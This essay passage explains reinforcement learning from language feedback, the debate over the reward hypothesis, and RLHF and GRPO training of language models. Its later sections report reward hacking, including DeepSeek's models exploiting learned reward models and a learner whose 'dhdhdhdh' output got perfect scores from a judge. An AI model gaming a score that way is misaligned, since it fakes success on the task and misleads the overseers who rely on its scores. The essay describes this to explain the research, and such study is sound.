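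Weston's teacher was a script with a small stock of replies, and its "student" spread its wrong answers evenly. In a test with only yes-or-no replies, accuracy on stories fell from 93 to 68 per cent when Weston made half of the wrong answers "bathroom". The program also learned from a fixed set of answers instead of its own, so, as Weston noted, this was not reinforcement learning. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) applied the method to a learner that kept updating as it received replies. Without a balance of positive and negative feedback, that learner ended up predicting the same output every time.

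### Working out what the teacher wants

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) paired 208 people online. In each pair, a learner steered a robot that collected coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points, and a teacher who could see the values sent whatever chat messages they liked after each round. Teachers judged what the learner had done ("Good job") in 63 per cent of rounds, described the objects ("Yellow is bad") in 34 per cent, and said what the learner should have done ("Top left would have been better") in only 6 per cent. They began mostly with descriptions and moved towards judgements as the learner improved.

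To learn from all three, the program gives each message a sentiment score and works out what the message is about. "Good job" is about the objects the robot has just collected, "yellow circles are bad" is about yellow circles, and "top left would have been better" is about the objects in that corner. The program then looks for object values that explain the scores. Suppose the robot collects two pink squares and a yellow circle, and the teacher's "Good job" scores 6. If p is the value of a pink square and y that of a yellow circle, then

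2p + y = 6

Many pairs of values fit this equation. If the teacher adds that yellow circles are bad, with a score of −10, then y = −10 and p = 8. (The actual program allows for noise in the scores and keeps a range of likely values.)

Sumers and colleagues built two programs of this kind and a neural network that learned to predict values directly from the conversations. All three learned from new human teachers. The best, which made extra assumptions about how people speak, performed nearly as well as human learners, even though the humans had also seen their own scores.

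In this game, language served a different purpose from Weston's corrections. The program learned from the messages what its goal was, and the researchers had assumed from the start that the goal was a sum of points. Once the program knew what the objects were worth, choosing the best ones was easy.

### Why language stayed marginal

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019), by Luketina and colleagues, brought much of this work together, with references ranging from navigation instructions and text-based games to the Civilization player. Madureira and Schlangen (2020), in *An Overview of Natural Language State Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, summarise the survey as separating tasks that inherently involve language, such as following instructions, from tasks where language is an optional aid, such as winning a game with a manual. The International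 Conference on Machine Learning held its first workshop on the subject only in 2020. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* found that researchers used "advice" to mean rules, preferences, explanations, feedback and sometimes demonstrations, which made their results hard to compare.

The main obstacle was probably that each new task still needed its own work on vocabulary, such as the thousands of descriptions of one Atari game. The same problem had limited the rule languages of the 1990s. Goyal and colleagues tried word and sentence representations learned from large amounts of text, but these captured only part of what a reader knows.

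Large language models overtook this approach in the early 2020s. They learn a great deal about language before anyone gives them a task, so a person can write an instruction or correction without first building a vocabulary for it. Written comments became a practical training signal only after this change, which supports the view that understanding them had been the main obstacle.

The gains were also modest for the effort. Saving 28 per cent of the steps in an Atari game matters little if a computer can run the extra steps overnight, and collecting the descriptions takes people's time. Language would have been more useful on a physical robot, where every trial is slow and may break something, but most of these experiments used games.

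Standard software made it easier to leave language out. In 2016 the company OpenAI released Gym, a collection of test problems with a common interface. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) describes the collection and a website of public scoreboards. A learning program sends Gym an action and gets back an observation and a numerical reward, so the same program can run on hundreds of problems with few changes. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes Gym's successor, calls it the de facto standard for the field.

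Language was already marginal in reinforcement learning in 2009, so Gym didn't cause its neglect. But Gym gave researchers a ready-made place for a reward and none for a teacher's comment, and a learner that had received extra help would have been hard to compare with the others on a scoreboard. Researchers could still put a sentence in the observation, alongside the picture of the game, but the learner would usually have had to work out what it meant from the rewards alone.

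## Can every goal be written as a sum of rewards?

Sutton published the reward hypothesis on a web page in 2004 and has credited the suggestion to Michael Littman, a computer scientist who later lectured on it. The hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number. For years researchers mostly treated it as a background assumption. When they began to test it, they found that whether it holds depends on what counts as a goal.

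If a goal is one particular behaviour, the hypothesis is true and the proof is short. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) give the learner +1 whenever it takes the action that the desired policy would take in that state, and −1 otherwise, so it earns the most reward by following that policy. But whoever writes this reward must already know the right action in every state, so the reward amounts to instruction given as a number.

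People usually mean more by a goal than a single best behaviour. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small grid with a goal square and a fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" picks out the best behaviour without ranking the others, yet a robot that stands still forever is clearly better than one that drives into the fire. Once a goal includes a ranking, it is no longer obvious that some reward matches it.

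### "Reward is enough" and its critics

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Sutton and colleagues proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A footnote distinguishes this from Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which is about which goals rewards can represent. The newer proposal is about the abilities a learner acquires by pursuing any one of those goals.

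Silver and colleagues argue that in a complex world, even a simple goal can require many abilities. A squirrel that wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves. It doesn't need separate goals for perception, memory and social intelligence, and the single goal explains why it has each ability and how the abilities fit together. They point to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had studied openings, tactics and endgames separately and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned them together and found new openings. They suggest that in a rich enough world, even a reward of +1 for every round pebble collected might produce intelligence, because the collector would benefit from tools, vehicles and persuading people to help.

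Go has an agreed winner, so AlphaZero's success doesn't test whether one number can capture conflicting aims. Silver and colleagues address this briefly, writing that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They regard methods designed for several objectives as solutions to special cases that a solution to the general problem would also cover.

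In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argued the opposite. A single reward is a special case of several rewards, so a method for several rewards also works for one, but not the reverse. They also pointed out that some compromises between rewards never score highest in a weighted sum, whatever the weights.

Suppose a water authority can send its whole supply to one of two villages or share it, which wastes some of the water:

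| Plan | Village A gets | Village B gets | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| All to B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Share | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the weights add up to 1, one village has a weight of at least 0.5, so sending everything to that village scores at least 5, while sharing always scores 4.

This is a good argument against weighted sums, but not against single numbers. The authority could score each plan by what the worse-off village gets, which gives 0, 0 and 4. A learner could receive that score at the end of the day, as long as the state includes a running total for each village. The example is therefore compatible with Silver and colleagues' general position.

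Vamplew and colleagues also argued from biology that animals have many drives whose relative importance changes, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) criticizes the reward hypothesis but rejects this argument against it. A fixed function can combine many drives into one number, and hunger can be part of the state.

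Their practical arguments for keeping the numbers apart are stronger, and they apply even when one number could express the goal. If a robot's owner decides that collisions matter twice as much, a robot that learned separate values for deliveries and collisions can adapt almost immediately, whereas one trained only on the combined number must learn again. Separate values also let people see which trade-off the robot made. The pebble collector reminded Vamplew and colleagues of a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent program told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every resource.

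Silver and Sutton returned to the subject in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which argues that agents should learn mainly from measured results in the world rather than from people's judgements of an action before its effects are seen. If a user wants to get fitter, a learned function might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a reward, and the user's later reactions could change the combination. This partly answers the point about changing goals, but the agent still maximises a single number at any one time.

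### Four axioms about gambles

Economists had studied a similar problem since the 1940s. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern asked when a person's preferences can be represented by giving each outcome a number, its *utility*, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. This is possible exactly when the preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
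|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, you prefer one or find them equally good | You can compare an apple with a banana |
| Transitivity | Your preferences don't go round in a circle | If you prefer an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, you prefer an apple to chocolate |
| Independence | Mixing both options with the same chance of a third doesn't change your preference | If you prefer an apple to a banana, you prefer "heads an apple, tails chocolate" to "heads a banana, tails chocolate" |
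| Continuity | Some mixture of the best and worst options is exactly as good as the middle one | Some chance of an apple, with chocolate otherwise, is as good as a certain banana |

Independence is the least obvious of these. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend it by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If it shows tails, you get chocolate whichever gamble you chose. If it shows heads, you are choosing between an apple and a banana, and you prefer the apple.

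Continuity lets us turn preferences into numbers. We can set the apple's utility at 1 and the chocolate's at 0. If a guaranteed banana is exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of an apple and a 30 per cent chance of chocolate, the banana's utility is 0.7.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) applied the axioms to *histories*, the full sequences of what a learner observes and does. If someone's preferences between gambles over histories satisfy all four axioms, every history has a utility. That utility can be turned into a sum of rewards by giving each step a reward equal to the change in utility that step brings. When the rewards are added, the intermediate utilities cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping.

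So any goal that satisfies the four axioms can be written as a sum of rewards, if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. But with two actions there are 2^1,000 possible sequences of 1,000 actions, and nobody could write down or learn a separate reward for each. Most of the dispute is therefore about *Markov rewards*, which depend only on the most recent step and which standard algorithms such as Q-learning assume.

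### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues found that one more condition closes the gap. They call it *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t be a single step, and let A and B be two possible futures. Putting t in front of both futures must multiply the difference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

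The axiom itself is a statement about preferences and doesn't mention utilities. It requires indifference between these two gambles:

- t and then A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B
- t and then B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A

When γ(t) is 1, both probabilities are one half. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you go to a concert or a lecture. Before the toss, you must choose whether to queue for ten minutes if it is the concert or if it is the lecture. The axiom requires you to be indifferent between these two options, however much you prefer the concert.

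The sum of rewards follows in one line. Let B be an empty future in which nothing more happens, with a utility of 0. Then

u(t, then A) = u(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

If u(t) is the reward for the step, this is the recursion behind Bellman's equation, with a discount that may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward and a discount of this kind exist if and only if the preferences satisfy the five axioms. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, γ = 1 gives a plain sum, and a step with γ = 0 can end an episode.

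Each step therefore comes with two numbers, a reward and a discount. Bowling and colleagues reduce these to one by letting the designer multiply each reward by the earlier discounts before sending it, but the designer then has to keep track of those discounts.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had come close to this result a year earlier. They showed that if the past never changes how someone ranks the possible futures, each step needs a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. For example, a long walk might make every later dinner 50% more enjoyable. The ranking of dinners stays the same, but the differences between them grow, and a plain sum can't represent that. A plain sum requires a stronger axiom, *additivity*, which in practice means that the learner can ignore any part of a history that is already fixed and optimise the rest separately.

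### A second move that must differ from the first

Abel and colleagues imagined a designer, Alice, who tries to convey a task to a learner, Bob, through a Markov reward. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. For each type, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

One of their examples reduces to a robot that presses a button twice, choosing left (L) or right (R) each time. Alice accepts LR and RL but not LL or RR. After the first press, the robot is in the same state whichever button it chose. Let a(L) and a(R) be the rewards for the first press, and b(L) and b(R) those for the second. Alice needs both of the following:

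- LR beats LL: a(L) + b(R) > a(L) + b(L), so b(R) > b(L)
- RL beats RR: a(R) + b(L) > a(R) + b(R), so b(L) > b(R)

These contradict each other, so no such rewards exist. Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies b(L) and b(R) by the same factor within each comparison. The task violates the fifth axiom because pressing R is better than pressing L after an L, but worse after an R. A factor between 0 and 1 can shrink the difference between two futures but can't reverse it.

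The repair is to make the first press part of the state. The first press earns nothing, and the second earns the following:

| First press | Reward for L | Reward for R |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 0 |

LR and RL now total 1, and LL and RR total 0. The problem was that the state left out something Alice cared about, not the use of a single number. The maze with ten forks doesn't have this problem, because its passages don't rejoin and the robot's position shows every turn it has made. Adding memory can greatly increase the number of states, though. If the right move depended on ten earlier choices in some arbitrary way, the state would need 1,024 versions.

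Alice can sometimes avoid the problem by requiring less of the rewards. Suppose she also accepts LL, so that only RR is bad. If she requires the three acceptable histories to score the same, L and R must earn equal rewards at each step, and RR ties with the others. If she only requires every acceptable history to outscore every unacceptable one, a reward of 1 for each L works. LL then scores 2, LR and RL score 1, and RR scores 0. This looser standard still doesn't work for her original task. LR and RL together use the same four rewards as LL and RR together, so the two acceptable histories can't both outscore the two unacceptable ones.

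Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checking whether any reward fitted each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The failures are therefore not confined to a few contrived cases, but the experiment doesn't show how often real designers run into them, since people don't choose their goals at random.

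In another, less worrying example of theirs, Alice wants the robot to behave in a certain way in a room it never enters. No reward can favour the policy she wants over one that differs only in that room, because the two lead to identical behaviour. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that goals concern what actually happens. That assumption still allows someone to care what a robot would do in a fire. If there is any chance of a fire, policies that differ only in how the robot responds to one can lead to different outcomes, so a reward can distinguish them.

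### A limit on an average

Some goals can't be written as a sum of rewards even if the learner remembers more of the past. With a *constrained* goal, the learner must maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. Bowling and colleagues give an example with four possible histories. In the version below, the learner should get the highest average benefit it can while keeping the average safety margin at 0 or above.

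| History | Benefit | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

A coin toss between RL and RR is better than the certainty of LL, because the coin toss's average margin of 0 is allowed and LL's margin of −1 is not. The next step is to give each option an even chance of being replaced by RR.

| Option | Average benefit | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
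| Coin toss between RL and RR | 0.5 | 0 |
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| Coin toss, mixed with RR | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| LL, mixed with RR | 0.5 | 0 |

Both mixtures are within the limit, and the one containing LL has more benefit, so the preference has reversed. That violates independence.

The goal also violates continuity. The coin toss is better than RR, and RR is better than LL, so continuity requires some mixture of the coin toss and LL to be just as good as RR. No such mixture exists, because any chance of LL, however small, pushes the average margin below 0 and makes the mixture worse than RR. With no chance of LL, the mixture is just the coin toss, which is better than RR.

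We could try to write this goal as a reward equal to the benefit plus w times the margin. LL then earns 1 − w and RR earns w. If w is below 0.5, the learner always chooses LL and breaks the limit. If w is above 0.5, it always chooses RR and gets no benefit. At exactly 0.5 the two tie, so the learner has no reason to prefer the half-and-half mixture the goal requires.

Whether the problem lies with the reward or the axiom depends on what the average means. If a regulator averages a factory's emissions over many days, the goal is sensible, because clean days offset dirty ones. The argument about the coin that has already landed is then unconvincing, since the outcomes on heads and tails count towards the same limit. For a decision made once, the goal is much stranger, because whether LL is acceptable would depend on something that could have happened but didn't. If the regulator instead checks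 the actual total at the end of the year, adding a running total to the state and a large penalty for exceeding the limit would usually be enough.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* applies the same idea to living things. An animal has to meet minimum requirements, and if these are limits on expected amounts, they violate the independence and continuity axioms.

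### Risk

Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, prove that scalar Markov rewards can't express certain tasks of three kinds: tasks with several objectives, risk-averse tasks, and *modal* tasks, which concern what is possible. Tasks with several objectives raise the issues already described. Risk aversion should be divided into cases, because scalar Markov rewards can express some forms of caution.

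Bowling and colleagues describe a learner that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to add 0 or 1. One could score a plan by its average total minus three times the variance, which measures how widely the totals spread.

| Plan | Possible totals | Average | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Take the opposite of the first number | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

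The better-scoring plan depends on the first number, so the learner has to remember it, much as the robot had to remember its first button. Bowling and colleagues note that adding memory to the state solves this case. But the fault here lies mainly in the goal, because the scoring rule is hard to defend. Always taking 1 leads to the same total or a higher one, yet the rule ranks it lower because of variation that could only raise the total.

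Ordinary caution satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose the utility of an amount of money is its square root, so each extra pound matters less than the one before. A certain £4 then has a utility of 2, while an even chance of £9 or nothing has an expected utility of 1.5, even though it pays £4.50 on average. A learner can maximise this utility if the state includes the total so far. Silver and colleagues were therefore right that a scalar reward can represent at least this kind of risk aversion.

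The difficult case is the Allais paradox, which the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In its usual form, people first choose between a certain £1 million and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million, a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of £1 million and a 10 per cent chance of £5 million. Many people choose the certain £1 million in the first decision and the chance of £5 million in the second. The decisions differ only in an 89 per cent chance that both options share, which pays £1 million in the first decision and nothing in the second. Under independence, this shared part shouldn't affect which option people choose.

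Bowling and colleagues reply to this kind of evidence that people's behavior is distinct from their goals. That reply is fair if the choices are mistakes. It is less convincing if someone still wants the certain million after hearing the inconsistency explained, because their goals may include avoiding the regret of ending up with nothing.

### Values that people cannot rank

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) also question completeness in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who has written about values that may have no common measure, such as happiness and justice. Chang points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Likewise, a walk on the beach may be better than breakfast only in some respect. But a designer who writes a reward function has to assume that every pair of experiences can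 be compared.

Being unable to compare two options is different from finding them equally good, and a small improvement to one option can show which is the case. Suppose someone can't choose between a career in law and one in music. If they found the two equally good, an extra £100 a year in law should make them choose law. For many people it wouldn't, which suggests that they had no ranking of the two careers.

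Choosing an option doesn't always mean judging it better, though a defender of the reward hypothesis can answer that a machine has to act anyway, and that whatever it does amounts to a ranking. A person who tosses a coin to choose between law and music hasn't discovered that one is better. A reward function would record the result of the toss as if it were a judgement, and a learner would then consistently pursue the winning option. This hardly matters for a delivery robot, since its owner can decide how much to penalise a collision and accept the consequences. It matters more when the reward has to represent the values of many people who disagree.

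Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan say the reward hypothesis doesn't really deserve to be called a dogma, since Sutton offered it as a hypothesis and it led to much of the field's success. They don't ask researchers to give up reward, but they do ask designers to know which axioms they accept when they write a reward, and to stay open to other ways of describing goals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) takes a similar view and treats reward as a notation for goals, separate from the preferences it is supposed to convey.

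### Goals about what is possible

The modal tasks in *The Reward Hypothesis is False* pose a different difficulty. Suppose a robot must never go anywhere it can't get back from. A designer with a map of the building can write a reward that penalises the robot for passing through each one-way door. In another building the same door may open both ways, and the reward would then penalise a move that the task allows.

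Two robots could take the same path through the two buildings, and only one would have broken the rule. The rule therefore isn't a preference between histories. Bowling and colleagues assume that goals are such preferences, so their axioms don't apply to it. A designer could add "there is a way back from here" to the state, but someone would have to work that out separately for every building.

Abel and colleagues proved that an ordinary task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Alice may therefore need to know which environment Bob will face before she can write his reward.

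### Learning speed

None of these theorems concerns how fast anyone can teach a learner, so they don't affect Turing's 1950 argument. Abel and colleagues say they ignore how reward affects the learning process. The goal of getting out of the ten-fork maze satisfies all five axioms, but learning the route from its reward is still just as slow.

One of Abel and colleagues' experiments shows how much the choice of reward can affect learning. They trained Q-learners on a grid with a goal square and a fire, where moves slipped sideways 35 per cent of the time. Some learners received the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. Others received rewards that an algorithm had calculated from two acceptable policies, and found an acceptable policy much faster. The comparison isn't perfect, because the usual reward favoured slightly different behaviour. But most of the advantage probably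 came from the knowledge in the calculated rewards, which were based on policies that already solved the task.

A reward can also express a goal perfectly and still be a poor basis for finding a solution. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of the video game Zelda. A single reward for finishing the game states the goal, but no one knows how to break the resulting value function into parts at that scale, even with a perfect model of the game. The paper calls the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress on such problems and proposes eliminating the reward function. A proof that rewards can express every goal wouldn't refute this claim, because it concerns which mathematics will prove useful.

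Silver and colleagues don't claim that a learner should receive only its reward, and they don't guarantee how much experience it will need. They respond to the concern that the reward signal is "too impoverished" by saying that an effective agent may use other signals in its experience to help it earn more reward. For example, it can learn to predict what it will observe, or watch what other agents do. A teacher's explanation could be another such signal, although the agent would first have to learn to understand it.

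## Language models trained on a single score, 2017 to 2026

By the early 2020s, language models could read a teacher's explanation and write a sensible reply. Yet developers who trained them by reinforcement learning usually gave each answer a score without an explanation. The method came from work on simulated robots and video games, where the learner couldn't read.

### Comparing two clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train programs on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily define or demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. TAMER needed a person to watch the learner practise, which is impractical when practice takes thousands of hours. Christiano and colleagues instead collected a small number of human judgements and trained a *reward model*, a network that predicts such judgements,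 to supply the reward the rest of the time.

Three processes ran side by side:

1. The learner practised, trying to maximise the sum of the rewards that the model predicted.
2. The program picked pairs of clips from this practice, each one or two seconds long. A person chose the better clip, called them equal or said they couldn't be compared.
3. The reward model adjusted its predictions to fit the answers so far.

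The third step uses a formula called the *Bradley–Terry model*. If A and B are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, then

probability that the person prefers the first clip = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

If the first clip's total is 2 and the second's is 1, the predicted probability that the person picks the first is 73 per cent. If the person picks the second, training lowers the first total and raises the second. Elo ratings in chess convert the gap between two players' ratings into a chance of winning in much the same way.

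| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Mixed; better than the true reward on one driving game, stuck on the first level of another game |
| Backflip | 900, in under an hour | Repeated backflips, landing upright |

People judged less than 1 per cent of what the learner did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that, for an Atari game, about five hours of judging would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and computing would cost $25.

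The researchers asked people to compare clips because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. When someone said two clips couldn't be compared, the program discarded the pair. This avoids Chang's worry about values with no common measure but doesn't resolve it, because the reward model still gives both clips a number.

People had to keep judging the program's behavior throughout training. When they made all their comparisons at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely, because the reward model had captured only part of the goal.

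### From clips to answers

OpenAI applied the method to instruction-following language models in 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers used those rankings to train a reward model, which scored answers during reinforcement learning. People preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

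The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual arrangement, in which a reward model scores a finished answer and the program subtracts a penalty if the language model has drifted too far from a frozen earlier version. The penalty keeps the language model's answers close to the kinds that the reward model has learned to score.

So these models got instructive feedback, as written answers, before they got scores. Developers had reason to switch to scores, since judging an answer takes less work than writing one, and a model that only imitates people can't learn much that they don't show it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, adds that answers written by people often leave out the checking and second thoughts that a model needs to learn.

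A preference also leaves out most of what the rater noticed. Suppose someone asks when a museum opens. One answer is long and correct, and the other is short and omits that the museum closes on Mondays. The rater picks the long one because the short one would send people to a closed museum. The training data records only that the long answer won, which is equally consistent with the rater preferring longer answers. The rater could have explained the choice in a sentence, but the reward model needs many more comparisons to distinguish the two reasons.

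DeepSeek's developers trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. They kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall so that the model would be less likely to reward length. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, scored each pair four times. It could have written out its reasons, but the reward model learned only from the averaged result.

Training already began with words in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues gave their raters a description of each task. For one four-legged robot, they asked the raters to prefer clips in which it was standing upright. The robot learned better from the raters' choices than from perfectly consistent comparisons based on the true reward, apparently because of this hint. A language model could have read the hint, but the robot received it only through hundreds of separate choices.

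### Checking answers automatically

A computer can often judge answers to mathematics and programming problems. A *verifiable reward* is a score computed by an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer with an answer key or running the code on test cases. DeepSeek used such rewards to train R1-Zero, starting from a model that had learned only to predict text. The developers gave it no worked solutions. R1-Zero received one reward for a correct answer and another, with equal weight, for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format.

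They did not use learned reward models for these problems because they had found that a language model learns to exploit them during large-scale training. In this exploitation, called *reward hacking*, a learner raises its score without doing what the designer wanted, which is much harder when answers are checked against a key.

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the program compares each score with the rest of the group:

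advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers. Two pass and score 1, and six fail and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. A passing answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and a failing one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The program applies that number to every token in the answer, making each token more likely if the answer passed and less likely if it failed.

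Older methods for language models used a second network to predict the final score from a partly written answer, just as the pole-balancer's critic predicted failure from each position. DeepSeek dropped it because it was about as large as the model itself and had a very hard job, since a long answer may change direction several times. Without a critic, the program can't tell a good line from a bad one within a single answer, but it can still learn something from the whole group. In a simplified tally for the eight answers:

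| What the answers contain | Passing answers | Failing answers | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same opening line | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| A check of the result | 2 | 1 | +2.9 |
| A sign error | 0 | 4 | −2.3 |
| A pointless detour | 1 | 0 | +1.7 |

Training makes the check more likely and the sign error less likely, as it should. It also makes the detour more likely, because the detour happened to be in an answer that passed. Over many groups, detours should also appear in failing answers and lose their advantage.

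R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, writing 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the human competitors' average. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly stopped to check its work or try another approach, without having been shown how to do so.

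Groups in which every answer gets the same score teach the model nothing. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, give the probability of this for N answers that each pass with probability p:

p^N + (1 − p)^N

If a model has a 25 per cent chance of passing on each attempt at a question, the chance that all eight of its answers fail is about 10 per cent. At a pass rate of 1 per cent, it is 92 per cent, so the model gets almost no help on the questions it finds hardest. According to *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), DAPO, a later version of GRPO, drops questions that produce no passing answer, which avoids wasted work but doesn't teach the model to solve them. Another version, Dr. GRPO, stops dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the scores, which had biased training. If two of eight answers pass, each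 passing answer then has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing answer has one of −0.25.

In 2026 the dominant approach was still to give each attempt one score, often just pass or fail, according to *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026). Developers also use single scores for tasks without a simple answer key. For example, *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) trains a research agent with GRPO on the verdicts of language models. A fast model judges every result and passes uncertain cases to a second one.

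### One bit per answer

In the October 2025 podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, told Dwarkesh Patel that this kind of training amounts to "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may work on a problem for a minute and get one number, which the algorithm then applies to everything the model wrote. If the answer is right, even the wrong turns along the way become more likely. A person would review the work and decide which parts had gone well. Karpathy called reinforcement learning terrible, but said the earlier method, imitating people, was much worse.

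Thinking Machines estimated that a model learns about one bit per attempt. Each update depends on the text the model wrote and on the advantage. Because the text came from the model itself, only the advantage can add information about what the task rewards, and an advantage with two possible values conveys at most one bit. R1-Zero, which has 671 billion parameters, generated about 5.3 million answers in training. At that rate, it received at most 5.3 million bits, or roughly 670 kilobytes.

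Training on text supplies far more information than training on a single score. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had about three bits of storage for every token of its training text.

Thinking Machines points out that the one-bit limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods such as GRPO. A learner that also tried to predict what it would observe could get more information from the same attempt. That information is often available, in an error message for example, but a policy-gradient algorithm has no way to use it.

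### Why so little information was enough

Once somebody has written the questions and an automatic check for the answers, scoring another million answers requires no more human work. With a single score, the same algorithm can train a model on algebra, chemistry or code, and the model can find methods that nobody knew how to teach.

One bit about whether an answer succeeded may also be more useful than many bits about its wording. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* offers some evidence for this. Training a model to imitate its own successful answers token by token supplies far more bits from the same text, but works less well than reinforcement learning. The essay reports this as general experience and doesn't describe a controlled test.

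A model learns more from its scores if it already passes fairly often, like the robot that already had nine turns right. Developers therefore first train the model on text that resembles the target task. DeepSeek acknowledges that its base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code and could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, cites a finding that supports this explanation for some models. Random or even incorrect rewards can work as well as correct ones for models such as Qwen2.5-Math. A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so any improvement must come from abilities the model already had. Thinking Machines avoided Qwen models in its main reinforcement learning experiments because Qwen's earlier training on mathematical data makes it hard to tell what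 a model has learned from the reward.

The score works less well where nothing can check the answer reliably. DeepSeek added learned reward models for helpfulness and safety when it trained R1, the version it released for general use. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. The final stage raised R1's score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, from 62.1 to 87.6. DeepSeek still regards tasks such as writing as an open problem for large-scale reinforcement learning.

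Karpathy described a training run, with a language model as the judge, in which the scores suddenly became perfect, as if the learner could solve any mathematics problem. Its answers began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge had not been trained on such text and gave it full marks. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but the learner may then find another that scores well.

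### Scores for every step

One response to thin feedback is to score each reasoning step. A version of GRPO normalises these step scores across the group, then gives each token the sum of the scores from its own step onwards. If the three steps of an answer have normalised scores of +1, +1 and −1.5, their tokens get +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The last step, where the mistake was, gets most of the blame. Scoring steps also creates an incentive to add easy steps that score well, much as the simulated bicycle got a bonus each time it moved towards its goal.

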